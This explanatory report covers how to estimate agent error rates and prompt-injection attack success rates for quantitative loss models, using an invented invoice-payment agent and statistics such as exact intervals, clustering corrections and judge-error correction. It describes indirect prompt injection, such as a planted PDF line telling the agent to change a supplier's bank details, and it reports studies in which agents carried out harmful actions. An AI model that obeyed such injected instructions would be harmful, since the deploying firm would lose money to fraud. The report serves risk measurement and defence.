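# Estimating error and prompt-injection rates of language model agents for quantitative risk models

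## What a loss model needs to know about an agent

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in response to its input. A language model agent connects a language model to tools such as an email account, a database, a web browser or a payment system. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the software stops it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that receive instructions in natural language, form plans and then take consequential actions with little or no human oversight.

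An agent's tools can turn a wrong sentence into a loss. An agent with access to a payment system can send money to a bank account number it made up, whereas a chatbot would only have given a bad answer. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list three relevant differences between agents and chatbots: agents hold delegated authority, carry memories and partial plans from step to step, and read outside material that may contain instructions aimed at them.

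A firm that deploys an agent, or an insurer that covers the firm, may want to know what losses to expect each year. A quantitative risk model estimates this by multiplying the frequency of harmful events by their cost. Such an event starts either when the agent makes a mistake on its own or when an attacker takes control of it.

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. It handles 100,000 invoices a year, one at a time.

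### Runs, errors and injections

A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the final output, including all tool calls. For the invoice agent, processing one invoice is one run. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task execution", and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a "trial". In security work, the attacker makes the attempts, so "attempt" below always means one injected text that the agent encounters once.

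A task failure is a run that does not achieve what the user asked, whether or not it does damage. A harmful error is an action, in a run without an attacker, that would cause a loss if nobody caught it. If the invoice agent gives up because it cannot read a blurred scan, it has failed at its task and a clerk loses a few minutes. If it pays the right invoice twice, the company loses the amount of the second payment, but a test that checks only whether the invoice was paid counts the run as a success. Anthropic also mentions a solution that "failed" an evaluation as written although it was better for the user.

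*SEAM* (2026) has experimental evidence that a harmful error rate cannot be inferred from a completion rate. It paired tasks whose hazard was visible only on the agent's screen with harmless versions of the same tasks. The open-weight and flagship models completed 91.8–99.6% of the harmless versions, so they were able to do the work. But they also carried out the harm on 17.5–51.9% of the hazardous tasks when they reasoned before acting, and on 70.9–91.6% when they did not. Because the tests were built around hazards, these rates do not estimate how often an agent will make errors on a company's ordinary invoices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds the economic objection that a pass/fail score does not include the value of the assets at stake.

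A loss model has to count an agent's slips, such as clicking Delete when it meant to click Save, as well as deliberate steps that turn out to be harmful, because both can lose money. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only the deliberate steps. In its leading example, a user wants an account with limited privileges, and the agent misreads the request and turns on password logins for the whole system. The paper leaves out slips on the grounds that more capable models will probably make fewer of them. That is a sensible choice for safety research, but it would leave some losses out of a loss model.

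In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read (an email, a web page, a file, a tool result) to make it act for the attacker. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, also calls this agent hijacking. For example, a fraudster might send the invoice agent a PDF with a line telling it to replace a supplier's bank details. Natanzi and Tang trace the weakness to these systems receiving both data and instructions as natural language, and a delimiter or a strongly worded system prompt does not reliably separate the two. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) likewise separates agent-side failures, such as endless retry loops, from outside content that redirects a well-meant agent.

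An agent can complete the user's task even when an injection succeeds, as Du and colleagues note. For example, it might pay an invoice for the user and also change the bank details for the attacker. Du and colleagues measure attack success and task success on the same attacked runs.

### The loss equation

Trout and colleagues reduce expected loss to a product of three things: severity, probability and usage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reach much the same place from engineering, with the probability of a violation times its expected severity. For an agent it pays to split the probability by cause and to allow for checks that stop some harmful actions in time:

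**Expected annual loss = runs × [harmful error rate × (1 − catch rate for errors) × severity of an error + exposure rate × ASR × (1 − catch rate for injections) × severity of an injection]**

*Runs* is the number of agent runs in a year. Insurers call this volume "exposure", and Trout and colleagues prefer to take it from software usage records than infer it from a company's size or revenue. This volume is unrelated to the exposure rate later in the equation.

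The *harmful error rate* is the share of runs without an attacker that contain a harmful error. The natural way to estimate it is to test the agent on tasks like its real ones. Trout and colleagues call these tests performance evaluations.

*Exposure rate* is the share of the deployed agent's runs in which it reads an injection attempt. *ASR*, the attack success rate, is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, under stated test conditions. The error half of the equation needs no exposure rate because the agent can make a mistake in any run. Testers who attack an agent set the exposure rate to 100%, so the success rate they measure is not a yearly frequency. The equation also counts each exposed run as a single attempt, which underestimates the risk if one email thread carries several.

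*Catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, filter or permission check stops before loss occurs. An analyst can easily count the same safeguard twice, once in the attack success rate (ASR) and again in the catch rate. For example, Du and colleagues tested a monitor that blocks or questions an agent's tool calls, and on one benchmark it reduced the average ASR from 38.7% to 16.5%. An analyst can enter the lower ASR, or keep the higher one and give the monitor a catch rate of about 57%, but not both.

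*Severity* is the money lost in one uncaught harmful event. The equation uses the average over uncaught events, which can differ from the average over all events. For example, if reviewers check large payments more carefully, the errors they miss will tend to be small. A few cases can dominate this average because, as Pan and colleagues observe, most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Severity also depends more on the deployment than on the model. Xu and colleagues simulated a portfolio of customers and found that a flat price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, compared with $569 for a price that accounted for the customer and the agent's recorded actions. The researchers' own rules generated those losses, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it in any real market.

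Errors and injections get separate catch rates and severities because an attacker chooses what to ask for. A mistaken payment goes to a real supplier for an arbitrary wrong amount, and the supplier will often send it back. A fraudster picks a large sum and an account they can empty quickly, and words the request to look routine to a reviewer.

Natanzi and Tang propose a looser formula, in which risk is an unspecified function of exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, the maturity of defenses, and observability, meaning how well an organization can reconstruct what happened. The injection half of the equation above specifies how the first four factors combine, with exposure rate, ASR, severity and catch rate as their rough equivalents. Observability has no term of its own, but it affects severity, for example, because a diversion of payments costs less if the company notices it in a day than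 if it runs for a quarter.

### Naming the denominator

Each rate in the equation must have a denominator that matches the quantity it multiplies. Pan and colleagues show why the denominator matters, using records of California's self-driving car tests from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593 versus 0.083). For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest replacing miles with task-hours or tool calls. They refuse to estimate rates from collections of AI incident reports because nobody recorded how much the systems were used.

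Published percentages about agents need the same care. Jones and colleagues report that they elicited harmful behavior from one model in up to 72.5% of cases on operating-system tasks. Their denominator is a set of altered instructions, each of which an automated procedure repeatedly revised, based on earlier runs, to elicit a harm. If we entered 72.5% in the equation as the harmful error rate per run, we would estimate that the invoice agent makes 72,500 harmful errors a year.

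The equation uses runs because a run corresponds to a piece of business that the company can count. Some harm also can't be seen in any single tool call. In an example from Du and colleagues, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down.

Logs often give a rate per tool call all the same, and then somebody has to convert it. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is a harmful error and that every run has 10 calls. The chance that all 10 are harmless is 0.9999 to the tenth power, so the chance of at least one harmful call is

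1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 0.001, or 1 run in 1,000.

At rates this low, multiplying by 10 gives almost the same answer, but multiplication overestimates at high rates. With a 5% error rate per call, 79% of 30-call runs would contain at least one error, whereas multiplying 5% by 30 gives an impossible 150%.

The conversion assumes that every call is equally risky, that every run has the same number of calls, and that an error in one call doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The last assumption is doubtful, because an agent that misreads the supplier's name early on will probably repeat the mistake in later calls. If harmful calls always came ten to a run, the same log would mean that only 1 run in 10,000 went wrong. The true figure can lie anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and it can't be determined from the log's average. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the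 reliabilities of components without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If each harmful call causes a separate financial loss, the analyst can avoid the problem by using the expected number of harmful calls per run, 10 × 1/10,000, which is correct however the errors cluster.

### The invoice agent's point estimate

The company in the example ran its agent on 2,000 clean invoices, with no attacker involved, and found 2 harmful errors. It then tested injections in 20 scenarios, a scenario being one test situation with a fixed task, set of tools, place of injection and attacker's goal. With 30 attempts in each, it made 600 attempts, of which 3 succeeded, all in the same scenario. These are its inputs, every one of them invented:

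| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 a year | Count of invoices |
| Harmful error rate | 0.1% of runs | Test: 2 errors in 2,000 runs |
| Catch rate, errors | 90% | Guess |
| Severity, errors | $2,000 | Guess |
| Exposure rate | 1 in 10,000 runs | Guess; 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| ASR | 0.5% of attempts | Test: 3 successes in 600 attempts |
| Catch rate, injections | 50% | Guess |
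| Severity, injections | $200,000 | Guess |

At a harmful error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 runs a year produce 100 harmful errors. Checks stop 90 of them, and the remaining 10 cost $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total. One in 10,000 runs is exposed to an injection, which is 10 runs a year. At an ASR of 0.5%, those runs lead to 0.05 takeovers a year. Half of these get past the checks, and the resulting 0.025 events a year, at $200,000 each, cost $5,000. The point estimate of the total loss is $25,000 a year, or 25 cents an invoice.

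The company could budget for ten uncaught errors a year as a running cost. An uncaught injection happens only about once in 40 years on these numbers, so the $5,000 is an average over many years with no loss and an occasional year with a loss of $200,000. Only a simulation of many possible years would show that spread.

The choice of denominator also matters for the injection tests. The success rate is 0.5% per attempt but 5% per scenario, since 1 scenario in 20 had at least one successful injection in 30 attempts. Using 5% in the equation would raise the injection loss to $50,000, but that rate describes an attacker with 30 tries, and the equation needs the rate for one. Within the weak scenario, the rate is 3 in 30, or 10%. If real fraudsters all found that scenario and used nothing else, the expected injection loss would be $100,000. Based on its own hijacking experiments, CAISI advises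 looking at task-specific attack performance alongside the aggregate. For the invoice agent, the aggregate hides the fact that every successful injection came from one scenario.

The company counted one of the eight inputs, measured two and guessed five. The guess about exposure is the most uncertain. Across its interval, the injection loss ranges from $500 to $50,000 with the other inputs held fixed. The company could test the catch rates, for instance by slipping known bad payments into the reviewers' queue, but it has not done so. The two measured rates are better supported than the guesses, but they rest on only five events in total. Two errors in 2,000 runs could easily come from an agent whose true error rate is a few times higher or lower than 0.1%.

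## Turning test counts into a rate with an interval

A test produces a count of s events in n trials. The simplest estimate of the rate is s/n, which is 0.1% for the invoice agent's harmful errors (2 in 2,000 runs) and 0.5% for injections (3 in 600 attempts). A loss model also needs a measure of how far the true rate could plausibly be from that estimate. This is usually a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

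### The exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count when n independent trials share the same rate. Its upper limit is the rate at which a test would produce s or fewer events only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a test would produce s or more events only 2.5% of the time. A spreadsheet can find both limits from the beta distribution:

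lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, s, n − s + 1)

upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, s + 1, n − s)

For 2 errors in 2,000 runs, the interval is about 0.012% to 0.36%. If the true rate were 0.36%, a test of 2,000 runs would average about seven errors, and only 1 such test in 40 would have two or fewer. With the other inputs to the loss equation held fixed, the expected loss from errors could be from $2,400 to $72,000 a year, around a point estimate of $20,000. For 3 successes in 600 attempts, the interval is about 0.10% to 1.5%.

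Many evaluations report a simpler interval based on the normal approximation, p ± 1.96 standard errors, where p = s/n is the observed rate and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests with many questions, because the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. For 2 errors in 2,000 runs, this interval is −0.04% to 0.24%. The negative limit is impossible, but the upper limit is a worse problem for a loss model because it is a third lower than the exact interval's upper limit.

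Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal approximation for small tests. They simulated tests with known true rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They also give a formula for when the interval extends below zero, which in any large test happens when there are one to three events. With no events, the interval is a single point at zero.

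Bowyer and colleagues simulated rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few of them were close to zero. The approximation does worse on rare events. If an agent's true error rate is 0.1%, about 13.5% of 2,000-run tests will contain no errors, and the interval will contain the true rate in only about 86% of tests. In their title, Bowyer and colleagues warn about tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, but for rare events the number of events matters more than the number of runs.

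Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer either the Wilson interval, which is another approximation, or a Bayesian interval. For the invoice agent's error rate, the Wilson interval is 0.027% to 0.36%. It differs from the exact interval only at the low end, which matters least to someone worried about losses.

### Zero events and the size of a test

Suppose that the agent had made no errors in its test. The true rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could be before a clean test became implausible. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound, we set this chance to 5%:

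(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n runs produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. A test of 2,000 runs with no errors would put the upper bound at 0.15%, and zero successes in 600 injection attempts would put it at 0.5%. This bound is one-sided. The exact two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n.

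The rule can be rearranged to give the number of clean runs needed to support a claimed rate. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000, or three years of the company's invoices. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two, so the company would need about 4,700 runs to support 1 in 1,000 if one of them had an error.

An agent that meets the target can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 runs is only 22%. At 1 in 10,000, it is 74%. Repeating the test until the agent passes weakens the evidence, because an agent that errs in exactly 1 run in 1,000 has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The runs from failed tests have to stay in the count unless the company has changed the agent in between.

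A bound may be enough to approve a deployment, but a loss model works better with an estimate and a useful margin of error. For rare events, that margin depends almost entirely on how many events the test finds. With s events, the standard error is roughly 1/√s of the estimate, so getting within 50% of the true rate at 95% confidence takes about 16 events, and getting within 20% takes about 96. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding that many events takes about 16,000 and 96,000 runs, respectively.

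Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many runs. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per question / δ²

In his example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version has cut its harmful error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. To detect this difference of 0.05 points, the formula gives about 47,000 runs of each version if the two make their errors on unrelated invoices. Running both on the same invoices reduces this number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

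### Beta priors and Laplace's rule

Bayesian estimation starts with a probability distribution over the possible rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. A beta distribution is convenient here because the update is simple addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after s events in n trials is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and its mean is

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The prior is equivalent to an imaginary earlier test with *a* events and *b* non-events. Laplace's rule sets *a* and *b* to 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand and gives an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives an estimate of (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

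| Test result | s/n | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 0 in 2,000 | 0% | 0.050% | 0.025% |
| 2 in 2,000 | 0.100% | 0.150% | 0.125% |
| 3 in 600 | 0.50% | 0.66% | 0.58% |
| 200 in 200,000 | 0.1000% | 0.1005% | 0.1002% |

With 200 events, the choice of prior hardly changes the estimate. With two events, Laplace's rule raises the estimate by half, which would increase the invoice agent's expected error loss from $20,000 to $30,000 a year. With no events, Laplace's estimate is about twice the Jeffreys estimate however many clean runs there are, although both shrink as the test grows. An analyst who gets zero events should try both priors and also report the upper bound.

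Neither prior matches what people believe about a working agent. Before any testing, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the agent makes harmful errors in more than half its runs, and only a 1% chance that its error rate is below 1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a rate below 1% is about 6%. Both priors therefore tend to raise estimates of rare event rates, noticeably so when few events have been observed.

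A prior based on earlier data can shift the estimate more, and in either direction. Suppose a vendor found 5 errors in 10,000 runs and the company used this result as a Beta(5, 9,995) prior. After adding its own 2 errors in 2,000 runs, the company would estimate the error rate at 7 in 12,000, or 0.058%, and the vendor's test would count five times as much as the company's. That makes sense only if the vendor tested much the same agent on much the same work. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars reflect only the test results. They accept that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but point out that the information needed to set one is often missing or unreliable.

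The Bayesian interval, usually called a credible interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the updated distribution. For the agent's errors, it is 0.031% to 0.36% with Laplace's prior and 0.021% to 0.32% with the Jeffreys prior. Unlike a confidence interval, it can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

### When attempts come in clusters

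These calculations assume independent trials. The invoice agent's injection test breaks that assumption, because all three successes came from one of its 20 scenarios. If an injection works once in a scenario, another attempt in the same scenario is more likely to work than an attempt in a different one.

A simple way to allow for this is to treat each scenario as one observation. Nineteen scenarios have a success rate of 0% and one has a rate of 10%. The standard deviation of these 20 rates is 2.24 percentage points, and dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 0.50 points. If all 600 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.29 points. Since variance is the square of the standard error, clustering has tripled the variance, and the 600 attempts carry as much information as about 200 independent ones.

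Miller gives a general formula for this clustered standard error:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of different trials in the same cluster of (score − mean) × (other score − mean)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. It adds nothing on average if trials in a cluster are unrelated, and it grows when they succeed and fail together. On the invoice data, the formula gives 0.49 rather than 0.50 because it omits a small correction for having only 20 clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such calculations.

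When the clusters are of equal size, the increase in variance has a shorter formula, which survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario. The invoice agent has m = 30 and a design effect of 3, so ρ is about 0.07. With 30 attempts per scenario, even this weak correlation triples the variance of the estimated rate.

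The normal approximation can't be used even with the clustered standard error, because the lower limit would still be negative. A rough fix is to divide both counts by the design effect and compute the exact interval from the reduced counts. Three successes in 600 become one in 200, and the interval widens from 0.10%–1.5% to about 0.013%–2.8%. The single remaining success also fits the company's finding of one weak scenario.

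Clustering is even harder to deal with when a test finds no successes, because the data then contain no information about ρ. In the worst case, every attempt in a scenario has the same outcome, so 600 attempts without a success across 20 scenarios amount to only 20 observations. The upper bound on the success rate is then about 14% instead of 0.5%. The same caution applies to published prompt-injection tests that report no successes.

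Harmful errors can cluster too. The company should record the supplier for each run, because if both of the agent's errors came from one supplier's confusing invoice layout, the 2,000 runs contain less information than they seem to. Counts from live use have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues found that the variance of monthly disengagements of Waymo's self-driving cars was about twice what it would be for independent events. Once they widened the standard errors to match, an apparent downward trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

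### More scenarios or more repeats

For G scenarios with m attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / m) / G.

More repeats shrink only the variance within scenarios, whereas more scenarios shrink both parts. If we estimate the two variances from the invoice agent's results, we can compare several ways of running the test:

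| Scenarios × attempts in each | Total attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 30 | 600 | 0.50 |
| 60 × 10 | 600 | 0.37 |
| 200 × 3 | 600 | 0.31 |
| 20 × 90 | 1,800 | 0.45 |
| 60 × 30 | 1,800 | 0.29 |

Tripling the number of repeats barely narrows the interval, while spreading the original 600 attempts over 60 scenarios narrows it more. Writing new scenarios takes more work than rerunning old ones, so the design that takes the least work may still include some repeats. Repeats are also the only way to learn how weak a particular scenario is. The invoice agent's weak scenario had 3 successes in 30 attempts, which gives an exact interval of 2.1% to 26.5%.

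Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real evaluation results. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, has many variants of each math problem, made by changing details in a template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10. Intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the true score 99% of the time in the first design and only 51% in the second. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so going from 5 to 10 variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

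The same paper found much weaker clustering in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Differences between repositories typically explained only 3.4% of the variance in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. An analyst can't assume a value for ρ without data from a similar test.

Estimating ρ from the test itself is unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters to see how much the average moves. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two repositories. Taking ρ from separate earlier results worked better, and Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The invoice company has 20 scenarios, but only one had any successes, so its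 standard error of 0.50 points is a rough estimate that results from earlier versions of the agent would help improve.

This assumes that the company wants to know about scenarios beyond the 20 it tested. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If only the 20 scenarios mattered, the invoice agent's standard error would be about 0.27 points, because the choice of scenarios would add no uncertainty. Fraudsters will not limit themselves to those scenarios, so a loss model needs the generalized rate and its wider interval. Even that interval assumes that the tested scenarios resemble what fraudsters will try.

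NIST suggests estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution, and separates the variation between questions from the inconsistency on a single question. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On two tasks where the models averaged about 83%, they answered the same table question more consistently than the same logic question, but their performance varied more across table questions than across logic questions. Adding questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the table task, while repeating questions would improve it more for the logic task. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions.

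Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian version in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. In their simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. But its default settings suit ordinary accuracy scores, not rare events. The setting that controls how much clusters differ has a prior with a mean of 1, which implies that most clusters have success rates near 0% or 100%. With this setting at 1, the invoice agent's results would give an average ASR of about 2.5%, five times the observed rate. Anyone who uses this model for injections should choose priors for rare events and check how much the answer depends on them.

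### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Testers often use a language model as a judge to read the record of each run and flag harmful errors, because people are too slow or expensive. The judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the judge will on average report

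observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the invoice agent's true error rate is 0.1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 2,000 runs, the judge will flag on average 1.8 of the 2 harmful runs and 10 of the 1,998 harmless ones. The observed rate would then be 0.59%, almost six times the true rate. Using it in the loss equation would raise the expected error loss from $20,000 a year to about $118,000, mostly from harmless runs flagged as harmful.

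*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of this bias depends on the true rate. When the true rate is below a certain threshold, the observed rate is too high because false alarms outnumber missed cases. Above the threshold, the observed rate is too low. The threshold for the judge in this example is 4.8%, and almost any plausible harmful error rate for a working invoice agent would fall below it.

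If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form for failure rates in terms of the judge's true and false positive rates.

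The correction removes the bias on average, but an estimate from a small test is still imprecise. With 12 flags in 2,000 runs, the corrected rate is 0.11%. With 16 flags, it is 0.34%, and with 8 flags, it is negative. Chance alone could easily produce any of these counts. Even if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, nearly twice the true rate. Labeling all 2,000 runs by hand would reduce the standard error to 0.07 points.

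In practice, the company also has to estimate the judge's error rates from runs that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their formula:

variance of corrected rate = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful runs in the labeled set. When p is tiny, the sensitivity term is close to zero, so most of the labeling effort should go into harmless runs. With 200 harmless runs, the standard error rises to about 0.59 percentage points, which is too large to usefully estimate a rate near 0.1%.

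*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a labeled set, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% (61 of 70) and a specificity of 96.8% (91 of 94). To get an interval that accounts for both clustering and judge error, the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time, and reapplied the correction. But a judge with those error rates would give an uncorrected rate of about 3.3% for an agent whose true harmful error rate was 0.1%.

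Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting a corrected estimate. J is the denominator of the correction, so a low J amplifies every error. A high J is not enough for rare events. The judge in the invoice example has a J of 0.895, which looks excellent, but its false alarms still far outnumber the real events.

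For rare errors, it is better to use the judge as a filter and have a person check every flagged run. In the invoice test, that means reading about 12 runs instead of 2,000. The person's check removes the false alarms, so the company only has to divide the confirmed rate by the judge's sensitivity to allow for errors it missed. Checking a sample of unflagged runs is a weak way to estimate those misses because, by the rule of three, 300 runs without an error would still allow an error rate of 1% among the rest. Planting known errors is more efficient. If the judge flagged 27 of 30 planted errors, the exact interval for its sensitivity would be about 73% to 98%, so the correction would raise the confirmed rate by 2% to 36%, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having only two errors.

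Planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is grading. When Fiedler had one judge grade two models' answers to the same set of biology questions, the judge's J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The company should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity again whenever it changes the model behind its agent.

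## Estimating failure rates too small for ordinary testing

Suppose that in 1 of every 10 million runs, the invoice agent overwrites the supplier list and the next batch of payments goes to the wrong accounts, at a cost of $5 million. At 100,000 runs a year, the expected loss from this failure is $50,000 a year, twice the company's estimate for everything else. A test of 2,000 runs has a 1 in 5,000 chance of showing it. By the rule of three, the company would need 30 million clean runs, or 300 years of invoices, to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million.

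If an agent fails once in 10 million runs, a vendor whose agent runs a billion times a year would see about 100 failures a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to chatbots and finds that the gap between models depends on whether gibberish and failures to refuse are counted along with harmful answers. To estimate such rates with fewer runs, researchers have tried extrapolating from near misses, or making the failure more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change.

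### Elicitation probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes. The same input can therefore lead to a harmless output 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behavior the query's elicitation probability. Unlike a pass or fail result, this probability shows how risky a query is even if every output in the test was harmless.

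Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one output per request can miss harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from errors by the language model that judged the answers. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests that produced no harmful answers.

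A few inputs can account for most of the risk. If 99,999 invoices each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million and one has a probability of 10%, that one invoice contributes 99% of the expected failures. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict how high the largest elicitation probabilities will be in a deployment much bigger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
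2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many starting distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends toward one of three types. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm in step 3 falls almost linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give a heuristic argument for expecting this type and check it against data.

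Suppose the company tests 1,000 invoices for one kind of failure. One invoice in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 100,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 11.5, so a tenfold increase in the number of invoices divides −ln p by 1.2. Two more tenfold increases would give 11.5/1.2² ≈ 8.0, so the riskiest of the year's 100,000 invoices would have an elicitation probability of about e^−8, or 1 in 3,000.

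For a loss model, the average elicitation probability over all runs matters more than the maximum. Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one output. They simulate the n elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the rarest ones. Adding up the simulated probabilities would give the expected number of failures.

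### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured the probability that each query would get a particular harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

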